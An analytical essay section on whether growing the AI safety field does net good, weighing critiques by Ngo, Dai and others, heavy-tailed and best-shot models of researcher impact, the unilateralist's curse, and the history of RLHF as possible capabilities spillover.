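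Uncertainty about whether a project will help or hurt isn't enough by itself to support the objection or to value the project at zero. A project's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A project with a 40% chance of +300 and a 60% chance of −100 will probably do harm, but its expected value is +60.

DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, where he argues that we have no precise probabilities to average. We can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, and he thinks our intuitions can't make up for these gaps precisely enough, so we should work with a set of reasonable probability estimates. On his view, one strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every estimate in the set. If the ranking depends on the estimate, the two strategies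 are incomparable.

Suppose that a recruitment programme will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and that any probability of good between 45% and 60% seems reasonable. Its expected value could be anything from −10 to +20. DiGiovanni thinks that settling on the midpoint, +5, would bring back the arbitrary precision he is trying to avoid.

This also differs from an expected value of zero. If the programme's expected value were exactly zero, an extra benefit of 1 unit, such as a useful course for participants, would justify running it. If the range is −10 to +20, the extra unit only moves it to −9 to +21, so the programme remains incomparable with doing nothing.

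Neither the programme nor doing nothing is better under every estimate, so the rule can't show that recruitment is a mistake. A funder who accepts DiGiovanni's view loses one justification for recruiting but has no new reason to stop. The funder still has to decide, and may reasonably prefer an admittedly rough best guess to no guidance at all. This is a practical reason for using the guess, not evidence that it is accurate.

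We might also be able to estimate how much the undiscovered considerations matter. If researchers kept finding new ones that reversed their conclusions, we should expect more reversals. DiGiovanni says that nearly all the harms in his collection were already known. This is mildly encouraging, although it may only mean that few people have been looking for new ones.

DiGiovanni has invited criticism of the argument, most recently in *Cluelessness* (2026). The following month, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, someone asked him whether we would still be clueless about building the AI safety movement, and if so why. Of the explanations the questioner offered, he mostly favoured the one that we haven't yet developed the relevant theory, which leaves room for progress. If better theory and evidence ruled out every probability of good below 51%, the range in the example would become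 +2 to +20, and by his rule the programme would be better than doing nothing.

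## The case against promoting the field broadly

If a field is making things worse, even a careful, competent recruit adds to the harm, so the damage comes from the average recruit rather than the rare one. Four arguments against recruitment start from some version of this worry, but they differ widely in how much recruitment they would stop.

### Ngo on a field that defeats its own aims

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, published *What just happened?* in August 2026. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI capabilities over the past decade while calling the work safety (Ngo, 2026). His account includes the training methods behind ChatGPT, but his conclusion about promoting the field depends more on his explanation of how well-meaning people came to do such work.

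The field's stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, so researchers justified a project by arguing that things would go better with it than without it. Ngo thinks such arguments are too easy to make. The future could go in so many ways that almost any project helps in some of them, and someone who wants a prestigious job, or just wants to matter, can focus on those cases.

Ngo's main example is the overhang argument. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as cheap computing power, that could make AI progress jump once someone learns to exploit it. Some safety researchers argued for using these resources early so that later progress would be more gradual. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever input they wanted to speed up and assumed that some other input would still hold progress back. If enough people do that, no input is left to hold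 progress back. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a computing overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make the overhang bigger.

Colleagues can often catch this kind of reasoning, but Ngo says that people in AI safety, including himself, were afraid to criticise powerful figures in public and felt obliged to assume good faith. He once downvoted a post that raised the issue, probably because he feared that the field would alienate OpenAI.

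Ngo calls this pessimization, the tendency of people to produce the opposite of their stated goals. He is confident that neither people who pessimize nor communities that fail to hold them to account can be trusted with great power. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because judging that would take large-scale reasoning of a kind he distrusts. But with so much harmful and deceptive work mixed in with the good, he writes, it "no longer seems defensible to me to try to promote the field broadly".

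Ngo's argument is narrower than a case against all recruitment. He still thinks the alignment problem is real and that most progress on it comes from people close to the field, and he is mentoring several MATS fellows. In the comments he says that he is trying to improve "the peak" more than the mean, and that a disproportionate share of impact comes from people willing to take unusual paths. He therefore agrees with recruiters that exceptional people matter, but doubts that promoting the whole field is a good way to help them. Newcomers learn what counts as useful work from established researchers, whose standards he considers corrupted.

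One commenter on the essay is harsher about the recruits. This commenter would advise an average MATS fellow against taking even a governance job at OpenAI, doubting that the fellow would notice the pressures there. The commenter also suspects that the average fellow no longer knows the core arguments for existential risk well. That suspicion has no data behind it, and it conflicts somewhat with Kidd's account of MATS, which made participants explain in writing which threat their project addressed. But Kidd was describing the programme in 2023, when it was much smaller.

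### Were the benefits counted?

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check), gave Ngo the most detailed reply. Marks says he would have made many of the same choices as the researchers Ngo criticises, and that if those choices made things worse, he should change what he does. But he thinks Ngo lists the costs and assumes the benefits were close to zero. Current systems could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't. They write out their reasoning in roughly readable language, and they are somewhat useful for research tasks that can't be scored automatically. Marks credits safety work with part of this.

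Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of that to luck. He declines to weigh the benefits against the harms because he doesn't think anyone can reliably say what would have happened otherwise.

That refusal weakens his case. Another commenter points out that the researchers under attack claimed that other effects outweighed the harm of speeding up AI, not that speeding it up was harmless. Nobody can show that they were wrong without comparing the two. The commenter also argues that to "pessimize" a goal should mean leaving it worse off than if you had done nothing, whereas some of the criticism compares the field with a version of itself that worked only on alignment. By that standard, effective altruists would have pessimized animal welfare just by spending some of their time on other causes.

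Ngo answers that the reasoning was bad enough to discredit the people who used it, whether the work did more good or harm overall. But a commenter told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the sternest critics of mainstream safety work, had praised a paper from the research on training models with human feedback. Another commenter explained that Yudkowsky mainly liked its measurements of how the method breaks down under pressure. Ngo said the news moved him slightly from thinking the work had predictably gone wrong towards thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

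Which it was matters a great deal for recruitment. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a response to Ngo's other writing on the idea, argues that activists face strong opposition, so they often lose, make serious mistakes or see opportunists take over their cause. These failures don't show that the world would have done better without them. In AI, the likely replacements were optimistic futurists who would hardly have noticed the risks. Ngo replied that the concept could indeed demoralise people, and that it should count against the concept if he fails to pin down its mechanisms more precisely.

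If the field was unlucky or outmatched, its record is a poor guide to what new recruits will do, and more people might even help. If the field has a lasting bias, they will probably pick it up. Ngo's best evidence for a bias is that the mistakes he describes mostly led towards money, prestige and influence, which bad luck alone wouldn't explain. But selection could produce the same pattern even if the typical researcher reasons well, because projects that attract money grow and the rest stay small.

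Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gave his own group as an example. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how having no space to write out their thinking limited language models, and how to make the models better at acting on their own. The ideas looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group didn't publish them and went back to theory. It got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has grown in 2026. A group that had pursued the ideas would probably have become larger and better known. Recruits who follow the available jobs will tend to join such groups, so this version of the problem calls more for different funding than for fewer people.

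### Dai on visible and hidden problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025), Wei Dai argues that solving the problems leaders can see, which he calls legible, brings an AI system's release forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones, which he calls illegible. His argument does not assume that safety researchers reason badly.

Suppose a company will release a very powerful system as soon as researchers finish the legible problems, which need 600 researcher-years. The illegible problems need 100. With 100 people on the legible problems and 20 on the illegible ones, the release comes after six years, a year after researchers finish the illegible problems. If 50 recruits join the legible side, the release comes after four years, a year before the illegible problems are finished. But if five of those 50 work on illegible problems instead, the 25 people now on those problems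 finish in four years, about seven weeks before the release. In this example, the field can grow safely as long as it keeps at least one person on illegible problems for every six on legible ones.

Broad recruitment probably won't preserve that ratio by default. Dai notes that problems leaders overlook are also easy for researchers and funders to overlook. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), his own list, includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the possibility that AI systems will lack the philosophical competence to help with safety research. Few fellowship projects could start from either problem without a lot of groundwork.

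Dai thinks the most valuable work is making hidden problems visible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. His argument therefore applies to which problems recruits work on, and supports recruiting people for neglected ones. It also applies to where they work. A comment under Dai's list says that alignment work at AI companies is "almost by definition" on legible problems, except when people can explain why theirs isn't or when they make hidden problems clear to colleagues. Dai had felt uneasy when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. When a commenter suggested that Carlsmith might make hidden problems clear to colleagues there, Dai said he hoped so.

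The argument assumes that leaders will wait to release a system until its obvious problems are solved. One commenter calls this the halt assumption and doubts it, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems despite obvious problems, solving those problems makes the systems safer without bringing their release forward. The assumption probably holds best for faults that expose a company to lawsuits or put off customers, which are also the faults a company has most reason to fix without help from new recruits.

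Raemon, a commenter on Ngo's essay, builds on this by arguing that companies will eventually work on legible problems, once the failures become hard to ignore. Solving these problems early gains no extra time after that point, whereas slower progress beforehand gives people more years to work on obscure problems. The best reply is that a company can start working on a problem before it is obvious enough for the world to stop until someone solves it, and in that period an extra researcher can still reduce the danger. The person who made this reply still accepts that the extra researcher changes less than you would expect, because a company can put more of its own staff on a problem it already recognises.

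Dai also answers an objection he attributes to Paul Christiano, that you may need to solve a legible problem before you can solve a hidden one. For instance, learning to align today's models might be a step towards supervising much more capable ones. Dai questions how promising the current methods of doing that are, and asks whether there are even less visible problems that people could work on without bringing the release forward. Neither point refutes the objection. If some hidden problems do depend on legible ones, some recruits should work on the legible ones, though it is hard to know when they have done enough.

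### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

Dai worries that safety research speeds AI companies up. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite premise, that it slows down the companies that take it seriously. P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

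1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
2. Cautious companies, which keep to higher safety standards, advance more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong policy and advocacy movement, cautious companies adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers propose than reckless companies do.

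Suppose researchers show that an extra round of testing is necessary, but no law requires it. A cautious company runs the tests and falls behind a reckless one that ignores the research. Investors then back the reckless company because it is ahead, and its AI helps to build the next generation, so its lead grows.

The second premise is the weakest, as the essay itself suggests. In its favour, testing uses computing power, failed tests cause delays, and careful companies turn down profitable contracts. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense led to the company's designation as a supply chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. But the essay accepts that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, and it offers only a prediction that this won't last.

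A deeper problem is that much alignment work makes products better. Ngo complains about this, and Marks calls it basically inevitable. Research that gives a company an advantage can't also be the reason it falls behind. Premise 2 is plausible for safeguards that only cost money, such as long evaluations before release, but much less plausible for training methods that make a model follow instructions.

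Even if all four premises are true, they give only the direction of each effect, not its size. Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to lead, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if the cautious one does and 30% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 20%. New safeguards then halve the cautious company's risk to 5%, but slow it down. If its chance of leading drops from 50% to 20%, the overall risk rises to 25%. If it drops only to 40%, the overall risk stays at 20%, and with any smaller drop the research is worthwhile because the overall risk falls. The reckless company might also adopt some of the research. If that lowered its risk from 30% to 22%, the overall risk would fall to about 19% even if the cautious company had only a 20% chance of leading.

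This argument applies to technical recruits, and only while regulation is weak. The essay proposes more money for lobbying, advocacy and policy work, preferably without cutting research. It also asks readers to consider changing careers and to encourage their friends to do the same, so it is itself a recruitment appeal. The argument poses the biggest problem for the current intake, in which research fellows outnumber those in non-research programmes by more than six to one, although some of the research may concern policy.

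### Where programmes send people

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, depending on the incentives of the places it sends people. On this view, a recruiter doesn't need to identify dangerous individuals to predict harm. Two equally able and well-meaning graduates of the same course could have opposite effects if one joined an independent evaluator and the other a company that rewards staff for making its models more capable.

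Incentives include status as well as pay. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Habryka writes that working for an AI company, especially on capabilities, is "a pretty big hit to your reputation" in his own circle. Another commenter replies that in the wider, more professional part of the field, company employees look like the experts and have plenty of money, so it would be surprising if they weren't admired. Most people who join through a broad programme probably meet that wider group first.

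Ngo's experience suggests that good intentions offer limited protection. He thinks almost all the value of his and Daniel Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from learning to deal with people whose aims conflicted with theirs. He doesn't think either of them planned this, and it seems to him that most alignment researchers there became worse at dealing with such people.

Marks, who has reason to defend jobs at AI companies, accepts part of the criticism. He thinks speeding up a preferred AI company is very unlikely to be the best option for someone trying to improve the world. He prefers outside evaluators such as METR, independent groups such as Redwood, government institutes, and safety teams inside the companies. He also thinks gaining political leverage over a company is a weak reason to join it, because employees will lose influence as AI takes over more of the research.

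The safety teams are the disputed case. Habryka's principle would count against them if the incentives they face turn safety work into product work, and Marks concedes that work on a company's products often draws on staff who could otherwise work on capabilities. He still thinks many safety researchers need experience with production systems, because without it they would miss simple improvements and be slower to add new safeguards.

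Another commenter gives a more basic reason for sending worried people to AI companies. Somebody will build these systems, and if everyone who fears the result stays away, only people without that fear will build them. This is a good argument for having some cautious people at these companies, but a weaker one for sending one more. Marks says that many of the people working on capabilities at Anthropic already care about safety, so another would make little difference.

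Programmes could test Habryka's view better than they do. The MATS figure for alumni working in AI safety or security combines people at government institutes with people on companies' product safety teams. Even separate figures for each employer would not show when people hired for safety later move to capabilities work at the same company.

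## What more recruits do to the best and worst outcomes

A bigger field will probably contain both better and worse people than a smaller one, as recruiters hope and their critics fear, because the extremes of a group tend to widen as it grows. We can't tell from this alone whether the extra people do good on balance. That depends on how each person's work combines with everyone else's, and three simple models lead to different conclusions. Their numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for AI safety.

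### Recruits as independent draws

In the simplest model, recruits are independent draws from one distribution. Of every 100, 89 have no impact, 10 land in the beneficial tail and 1 in the harmful tail. Everyone in a tail does at least one unit of good or harm, and both tails have an index of 1.5.

If a share p of recruits falls in a tail with index α, the share whose impact exceeds a level x is p/x^α. Among n recruits, we therefore expect np/x^α people to exceed it. The largest impact is typically near the level that we expect just one person to exceed, and setting np/x^α equal to one gives

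largest impact ≈ (np)^(1/α)

Mark Newman's survey *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives both this shortcut and a full derivation. The result is a typical value, and at an index of 1.5 the average is about 2.7 times as high, because a group occasionally contains someone far more extreme.

| Recruits | Typical best outcome | Typical worst outcome | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
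| 1,000 | +21.5 | −4.6 | +270 |
| 10,000 | +100 | −21.5 | +2,700 |
| 100,000 | +464 | −100 | +27,000 |

Ten times as many recruits make both extremes about 4.6 times larger, so the worst outcome among 10,000 people is as bad as the best among 1,000 is good. The average impact per recruit doesn't change with the size of the field. Impacts within a tail have an average size of α/(α − 1), which is 3 units at an index of 1.5. With 10% of recruits in the good tail and 1% in the harmful one, the average recruit contributes 10% of 3 minus 1% of 3, or +0.27 units. The worst outcome equals 1.7% of the expected total among 1,000 recruits and only 0.8% among 10,000. The prospect of bigger disasters or greater successes therefore isn't enough to show whether growth is wise.

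The worst outcome can even outweigh the best when the expected total is positive. If the harmful tail has an index of 1.1 instead of 1.5, the worst outcome grows faster than the best and overtakes it at about 56,000 recruits, when both are around 316 units. The average recruit is still worth +0.19, so the expected total at that size is nearly +10,700.

That +0.19 depends heavily on the exact value of the harmful index, though. The average turns negative if the index is below about 1.034, and nobody could measure it that precisely. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes the usual method, the Hill estimator, which works from the logarithms of the largest observed values. Its margin of error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of cases. Reducing that margin to the gap between 1.1 and 1.034 would require nearly 300 harmful careers,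 or nearly 30,000 recruits if one in 100 has a harmful career.

With a harmful index of 1.1, most fields of 1,000 recruits would also have records that make them look safer than they are. The worst outcome in a field of that size is typically about −8, but 81% of the expected harm comes from harms larger than that.

The tails in this model describe impact, and they can be much thinner than the tails of success. In *some cruxes on impactful alternatives to ai policy work*, his write-up of a debate with Ben Pace, Richard Ngo argues that the two differ because someone else might have achieved the same thing. Leibniz invented calculus independently, so we would have had it without Newton. Likewise, a person adds little harm by doing something that somebody else would soon have done anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that either tail is as heavy as a list of famous successes and disasters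 suggests.

### When the average stops existing

As the index falls towards 1, the average within a tail, α/(α − 1), grows without limit. At 1 or below, the tail has no finite average. You can still calculate the average impact of any actual group, but as Newman explains, it could be completely different for the next group. If only the harmful tail has an index of 1 or less, the expected impact of a recruit is minus infinity, however rare harmful recruits are. If both tails do, the expected impact is undefined.

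*Theory of Financial Risk* points out that when the index is below 1, the largest value grows faster than the number of draws. With a harmful index of 0.6 and everything else unchanged, the worst outcome is typically about −46 among 1,000 recruits and −2,150 among 10,000. Beyond about 16,000 recruits, the worst person typically does more harm than the expected good from everyone else combined.

Although nobody can do infinite harm, Chen and Wang argue that models with infinite averages often fit real data better, and that the results of imposing a limit can vary or mislead. In the example, the average recruit is worth +0.14 if no recruit can do more than 100 units of good or harm, but −0.09 if the limit is 1,000 units. The sign depends on the size of the worst possible harm, which is hard to learn from a history in which it hasn't happened. Anyone who believes that AI could cause human extinction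 must set the limit very high for both good and harm.

Some real harms appear to have an index below 1. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyber incidents, and 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in firms. But they also cite an index below 1 for the financial returns from some technological innovations, so very heavy tails aren't limited to harms. All these figures describe events rather than careers.

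Citations are a closer match for research. Newman estimates an exponent of 3.04 for citations to scientific papers. His exponent is the tail index plus one, so the index is about 2, well above 1. He also warns that some quantities that appear to follow power laws don't, and that others, such as the sizes of forest fires, may follow one only up to a cutoff. It is therefore worth taking seriously that research harms might have an index below 1, particularly where a mistake could lead to a cyberattack or an accident, but no evidence shows that safety careers in general do.

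A very low index also means that dividing responsibility among more people raises the chance of a very large harm instead of lowering it. If a funder gives ten researchers each a tenth of the influence that one would have had, there are ten chances of an extreme harm, but each person would have to do something ten times as extreme to cause the same damage. At an index of 1.5, outcomes ten times as extreme are about 32 times rarer, so dividing the influence cuts the chance of a very large harm by about two thirds. At 0.6, they are only about four times rarer, so the chance rises to about 2.5 times what it was.

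*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes a stronger result for Pareto risks with infinite averages, where spreading the exposure raises the chance that losses exceed any given threshold. The same holds for gains, so a recruiter who thinks the benefits have a tail this heavy has a reason to spread influence widely.

Past harm is also a poor guide to future harm when the index is this low. *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) examines a large but finite population with an index of 0.5. A sample of 1% of that population has only about a 6% chance of having an average as high as the whole population's. If the harm done by safety researchers were distributed this way, the average harm done by the first 1,000 would almost always be lower than the average for an eventual 100,000.

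### When one success or one disaster is enough

Adding up everyone's impact makes sense if each contribution counts separately. But one person might solve the central problem of alignment, leaving a second solution worth little, or cause a catastrophe that a second reckless act could hardly make worse.

In this second model, each recruit has a 1 in 500 chance of achieving the success and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster. The two have equal stakes, so if both happen they cancel out. Call the chances s and d. After n recruits, the chance that nobody has succeeded is (1 − s)^n, and the next recruit adds a benefit only by succeeding when nobody else has. The expected benefit is therefore s(1 − s)^n, as a fraction of the stakes, and by the same reasoning the expected harm is d(1 − d)^n. The harm is larger when

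[(1 − d)/(1 − s)]^n > s/d

With these numbers, s/d is 20, and taking logarithms gives n > ln 20 / ln(0.9999/0.998) ≈ 1,575. The next recruit therefore has a negative expected impact once the field has about 1,575 people.

| Recruits | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected total (stakes = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 63% | 5% | +0.58 |
| 1,575 | 96% | 15% | +0.81 |
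| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 39% | +0.61 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | +0.37 |

Every recruit is still 20 times as likely to succeed as to cause a disaster. But in a large field, someone else has probably succeeded already, while the disaster probably hasn't happened. The field's net effect is positive at every size, but a field of 10,000 does less than half as much good as one of 1,575. So someone could accept that AI safety has been very good for the world and still reasonably want it to stop growing.

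The threshold is more sensitive to some numbers than to others. Making the disaster ten times rarer raises the threshold only to about 2,660, while making the disaster ten times as bad as the success is good lowers it to about 360. If the disaster is 20 times as bad, the first recruit has zero expected impact and every later one has a negative expected impact. AI safety's headcount is of the same order of magnitude as these thresholds, but that is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.

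If a field could see whether anyone had succeeded yet, each new recruit would be worth adding until someone did, because success would be 20 times more likely than disaster. After that, no further recruit would be worth adding. The threshold of 1,575 applies only when a field has to choose its size before it knows the results. AI safety is roughly in that position, because recruits need years to produce their best work and researchers may disagree about whether a proposed solution works.

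Economists have studied both halves of this model separately. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined public goods whose supply depends only on the largest contribution (best-shot) or only on the smallest (weakest-link). Many people competing for one prize of overwhelming importance to the community supply a best-shot good, and people who each look after one link of a chain supply a weakest-link good. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares the first to a city with several walls, where only the highest matters, and the second to a city with a single wall, which is as good as its lowest point. He shows that if you keep adding people who differ in how hard they find it to make an effort, a system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable, and one that depends on the weakest link becomes less so.

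People who hope a wide search will find a few exceptional people are treating safety research mainly as a best-shot good. Adam Mastroianni argues on his blog Experimental History that science as a whole is a "strong-link problem" and that in the long run the bad work doesn't matter at all. Marginal Revolution's *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023) quotes his contrasting example, food safety, where overall quality depends on the worst of what people produce.

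Mastroianni is persuasive about mistaken theories, which later scientists can discard. But discarding them takes time, and AI safety researchers may not have long. His argument also doesn't cover harm outside the literature. If a company releases a dangerous system because of a flawed safety test, a better test published the next year won't undo the release. Safety research probably contains some of both kinds of good, so we need to ask of each kind of work whether a bad contribution stays harmless until someone corrects it.

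Some people want a wide spread of outcomes. In the debate with Ngo, Pace argued that people should put significant effort into high-variance strategies, because most projects achieve nothing and a few achieve a great deal. A commenter on *some cruxes on impactful alternatives to ai policy work* said this might make sense if humanity has to clear some threshold to survive and we expect to fall short. If we expect to clear it, the commenter said, we should want less variance.

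For instance, suppose survival requires at least 100 units of safety work and the field's total follows a bell curve. If the average total is 50, doubling the standard deviation from 25 to 50 raises the chance of survival from about 2% to 16%. If the average is 150, the same change lowers it from 98% to 84%. Pessimists about AI should therefore be more willing than optimists to accept harmful extremes, as long as the wider spread doesn't also lower the average. Another commenter replied that this argument is incomplete, because a higher chance of survival is worth having from any starting point.

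Pace acknowledged that his strategy works only if the long tail is on the good side, which he thought it was. One commenter disagreed, saying that small groups of passionate people have often changed the world for the worse. Someone replied in agreement, citing revolutions as a classic case and OpenAI as a possible one, but doubted that many small groups had created a harmful technology that nobody else would have created.

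### The unilateralist's curse

In the model above, the chance of causing a disaster is simply a number. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how such a chance could arise among people who all mean well. Each of N people can take some action alone, and each wants to take it only if it does good. Nobody knows its true value, so each person makes an estimate with an independent random error. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is

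1 − (1 − p)^N

This formula also gives the chance of at least one disaster in the second model. In one of their examples, the action does one unit of harm and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. One person would take the action 16% of the time. With four people, someone takes it about half the time, and with ten, 82% of the time. For an action that does three units of harm, the chance is about 0.1% with one person, 13% with 100 and 74% with 1,000. Larger groups are therefore more likely to take any given harmful action, and they also take worse ones.

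Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, but it took only one landowner who was optimistic enough about the result. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

N is the number of people who could take the action, which can be much smaller than the number of people in the field. A new fellow who never hears about a dangerous finding can't leak it. The curse is therefore a stronger argument against widening access to sensitive results than against widening recruitment, although the two are hard to separate where researchers share their work freely. The model also assumes that people's errors are independent. If everyone learned the same arguments on one introductory course and made exactly the same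 mistake, 1,000 people would be no more likely than one to act or to notice the mistake.

In the model, growth helps when the action is a good one, because more people make it more likely that somebody will take it. But when anyone can block an action, more people make it more likely that a good one will be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, where a single member can stop a resolution that the others consider worthwhile. Similarly, if every safety organisation had to sign a public statement, each new organisation would make it harder to agree.

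The figures above also assume that people act on their first impression. Someone who knows that many others could have acted, and haven't, should wonder why. In another example, where the action is equally likely beforehand to be good or bad, each of four people should act only if they estimate its value to be above 1, whereas a person alone should act on any estimate above zero. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a principle of conformity, under which people hold back from acting alone.

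*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history is full of people who did great good by acting alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It adds that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold most people back. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, though they suspect that people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.

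Under this objection, more people still means more unilateral action, and the only dispute is whether there is already too much of it. The objection is most convincing for unpopular ideas and criticism of powerful institutions, and weaker for releasing dangerous technical information, which the essay itself treats as needing particular caution.

### Leverage and direction

The first two models treat recruits as interchangeable, but programmes look for talent. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field's founding idea was that a small group of very smart people could save the world, given enough money and computing power. A third model shows how selecting such people affects the best and worst outcomes. It again treats impact as leverage multiplied by a direction of +1 or −1.

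Suppose, as before, that 10% of recruits work in the wrong direction, whatever their leverage. If a programme finds people with twice the usual leverage, the best outcome is twice as good, the worst is twice as bad, and the average rises from +0.8 to +1.6 times the usual leverage. Selecting for talent therefore improves the average outcome, but it doesn't make harm rarer.

If talented people also have better judgement, a smaller share of them will work in the wrong direction. If selection doubles leverage, that share has to fall from 10% to 5% to keep the average harm per recruit the same. It has to fall further to keep the worst outcome the same. If selection multiplies leverage by k, and a share q of n recruits works in the wrong direction, the typical worst outcome is k(nq)^(1/α), where α is the tail index, so q has to fall by a factor of k^α. With twice the leverage and α = 2, that means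 a fall from 10% to 2.5%.

The average outcome is much less sensitive to the share of recruits who work in the wrong direction. Even if that share tripled to 30% among selected recruits, they would still do as much good on average as unselected ones. Someone who cares mainly about the average should therefore select for talent under almost any plausible assumption, but anyone who fears a single irreversible disaster should also want evidence of good judgement.

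In this model, what a marginal recruit adds depends on whether selectors can recognise leverage at the start of a career. If they can, they admit the people with the most leverage first, and each further recruit adds less to both tails. If they can't, the marginal recruit resembles everyone else, as in the model of independent draws. The usual case for broad recruitment assumes that selectors can't, because a programme that could recognise the best people in advance wouldn't need a wide search. A recruiter who makes that case can't also dismiss the harmful tail by saying that marginal recruits are too ordinary to do much damage.

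People also gain leverage from their positions, and a field may have only a few influential ones. More recruits would then change who holds these positions, but not how many there are. Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. More bidders make a large overestimate more likely. Similarly, if funders tend to back whoever is most confident, a larger pool of founders could produce more overconfident leaders, even if the average applicant stays the same. If funders instead reward track records of careful work, a larger pool gives them better people to choose from.

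### Observations that would tell the models apart

Duplicate discoveries are the best evidence on whether one success is enough. If it is, separate teams should reach the same results more often as the field grows, and the later results should change little. If contributions add up independently, the second-best piece of work should still be valuable. *Theory of Financial Risk* puts the expected ratio of the largest value to the second largest at about 2^(1/α), so the second-best contribution should be worth nearly two thirds of the best when the index α is 1.5. Harms can be duplicated too. If five groups find the same way around a model's safeguards within a month, the later publications may do little extra damage, and counting all five as separate harms would exaggerate how much harm growth does.

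You could test whether the unilateralist's curse caused a particular harm by looking for people who had the same opportunity and declined it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. Jan Kulveit's group also kept its ideas about language models to itself in 2023. If other researchers had often held back before someone published, that would be evidence for the curse. If most harmful publications came from the only people who could have produced them, the number of recruits would matter less than who those people were.

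Under the model of leverage and direction, we need a different comparison. Assessors who disagree about AI could score work by influential and obscure researchers, without knowing who did it, to see whether the influential work was more often harmful. If the share of harmful work were the same in both groups, selecting for talent would enlarge both tails together. If the share were lower among influential researchers, even people who worry most about the worst case would have a reason to select for talent.

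Any of these comparisons would have to allow for the time people take to become influential. If serious harm usually comes from people with a decade of experience, the harms visible today mostly reflect the few dozen people who worked on the problem full time in 2017. The thousands who entered fellowships in 2026 wouldn't show up in the record until the mid-2030s.

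## Whether safety research has sped up AI capabilities

Capabilities spillover is the best documented of the five kinds of harm, and some of the people accused of causing it have responded at length. A technique invented for safety can make AI systems more useful. People worried about AI can help build a company that then speeds up AI development, and recruits who meant to work on safety can take capabilities jobs instead.

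### How RLHF works

The technique at the centre of the dispute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it produces. It is useful when nobody can write a formula for the desired result, such as a helpful answer, but people can recognise one. For a language model, it usually works like this:

1. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. If you give it a question, it may simply continue with more questions.
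2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model produces several answers to each request, and human raters choose the ones they prefer.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
5. Engineers train the first model by trial and error to produce answers with higher scores.

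The scores translate into probabilities. If two answers have scores a and b, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. In the last step, engineers train the model to score highly but also penalise it for moving too far from the model that imitated people, because otherwise it tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

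Much of the dispute is about how much the last three steps add to plain imitation.

### From a safety project to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) says he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to study how people could supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge alone. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong later. He hoped that a working version would change that.

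Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him to use real human feedback instead of a simulation. The first systems learned simple behaviours in toy environments, and an early trial with language models wasn't promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, built a larger team to try again in 2018. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready to use in products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

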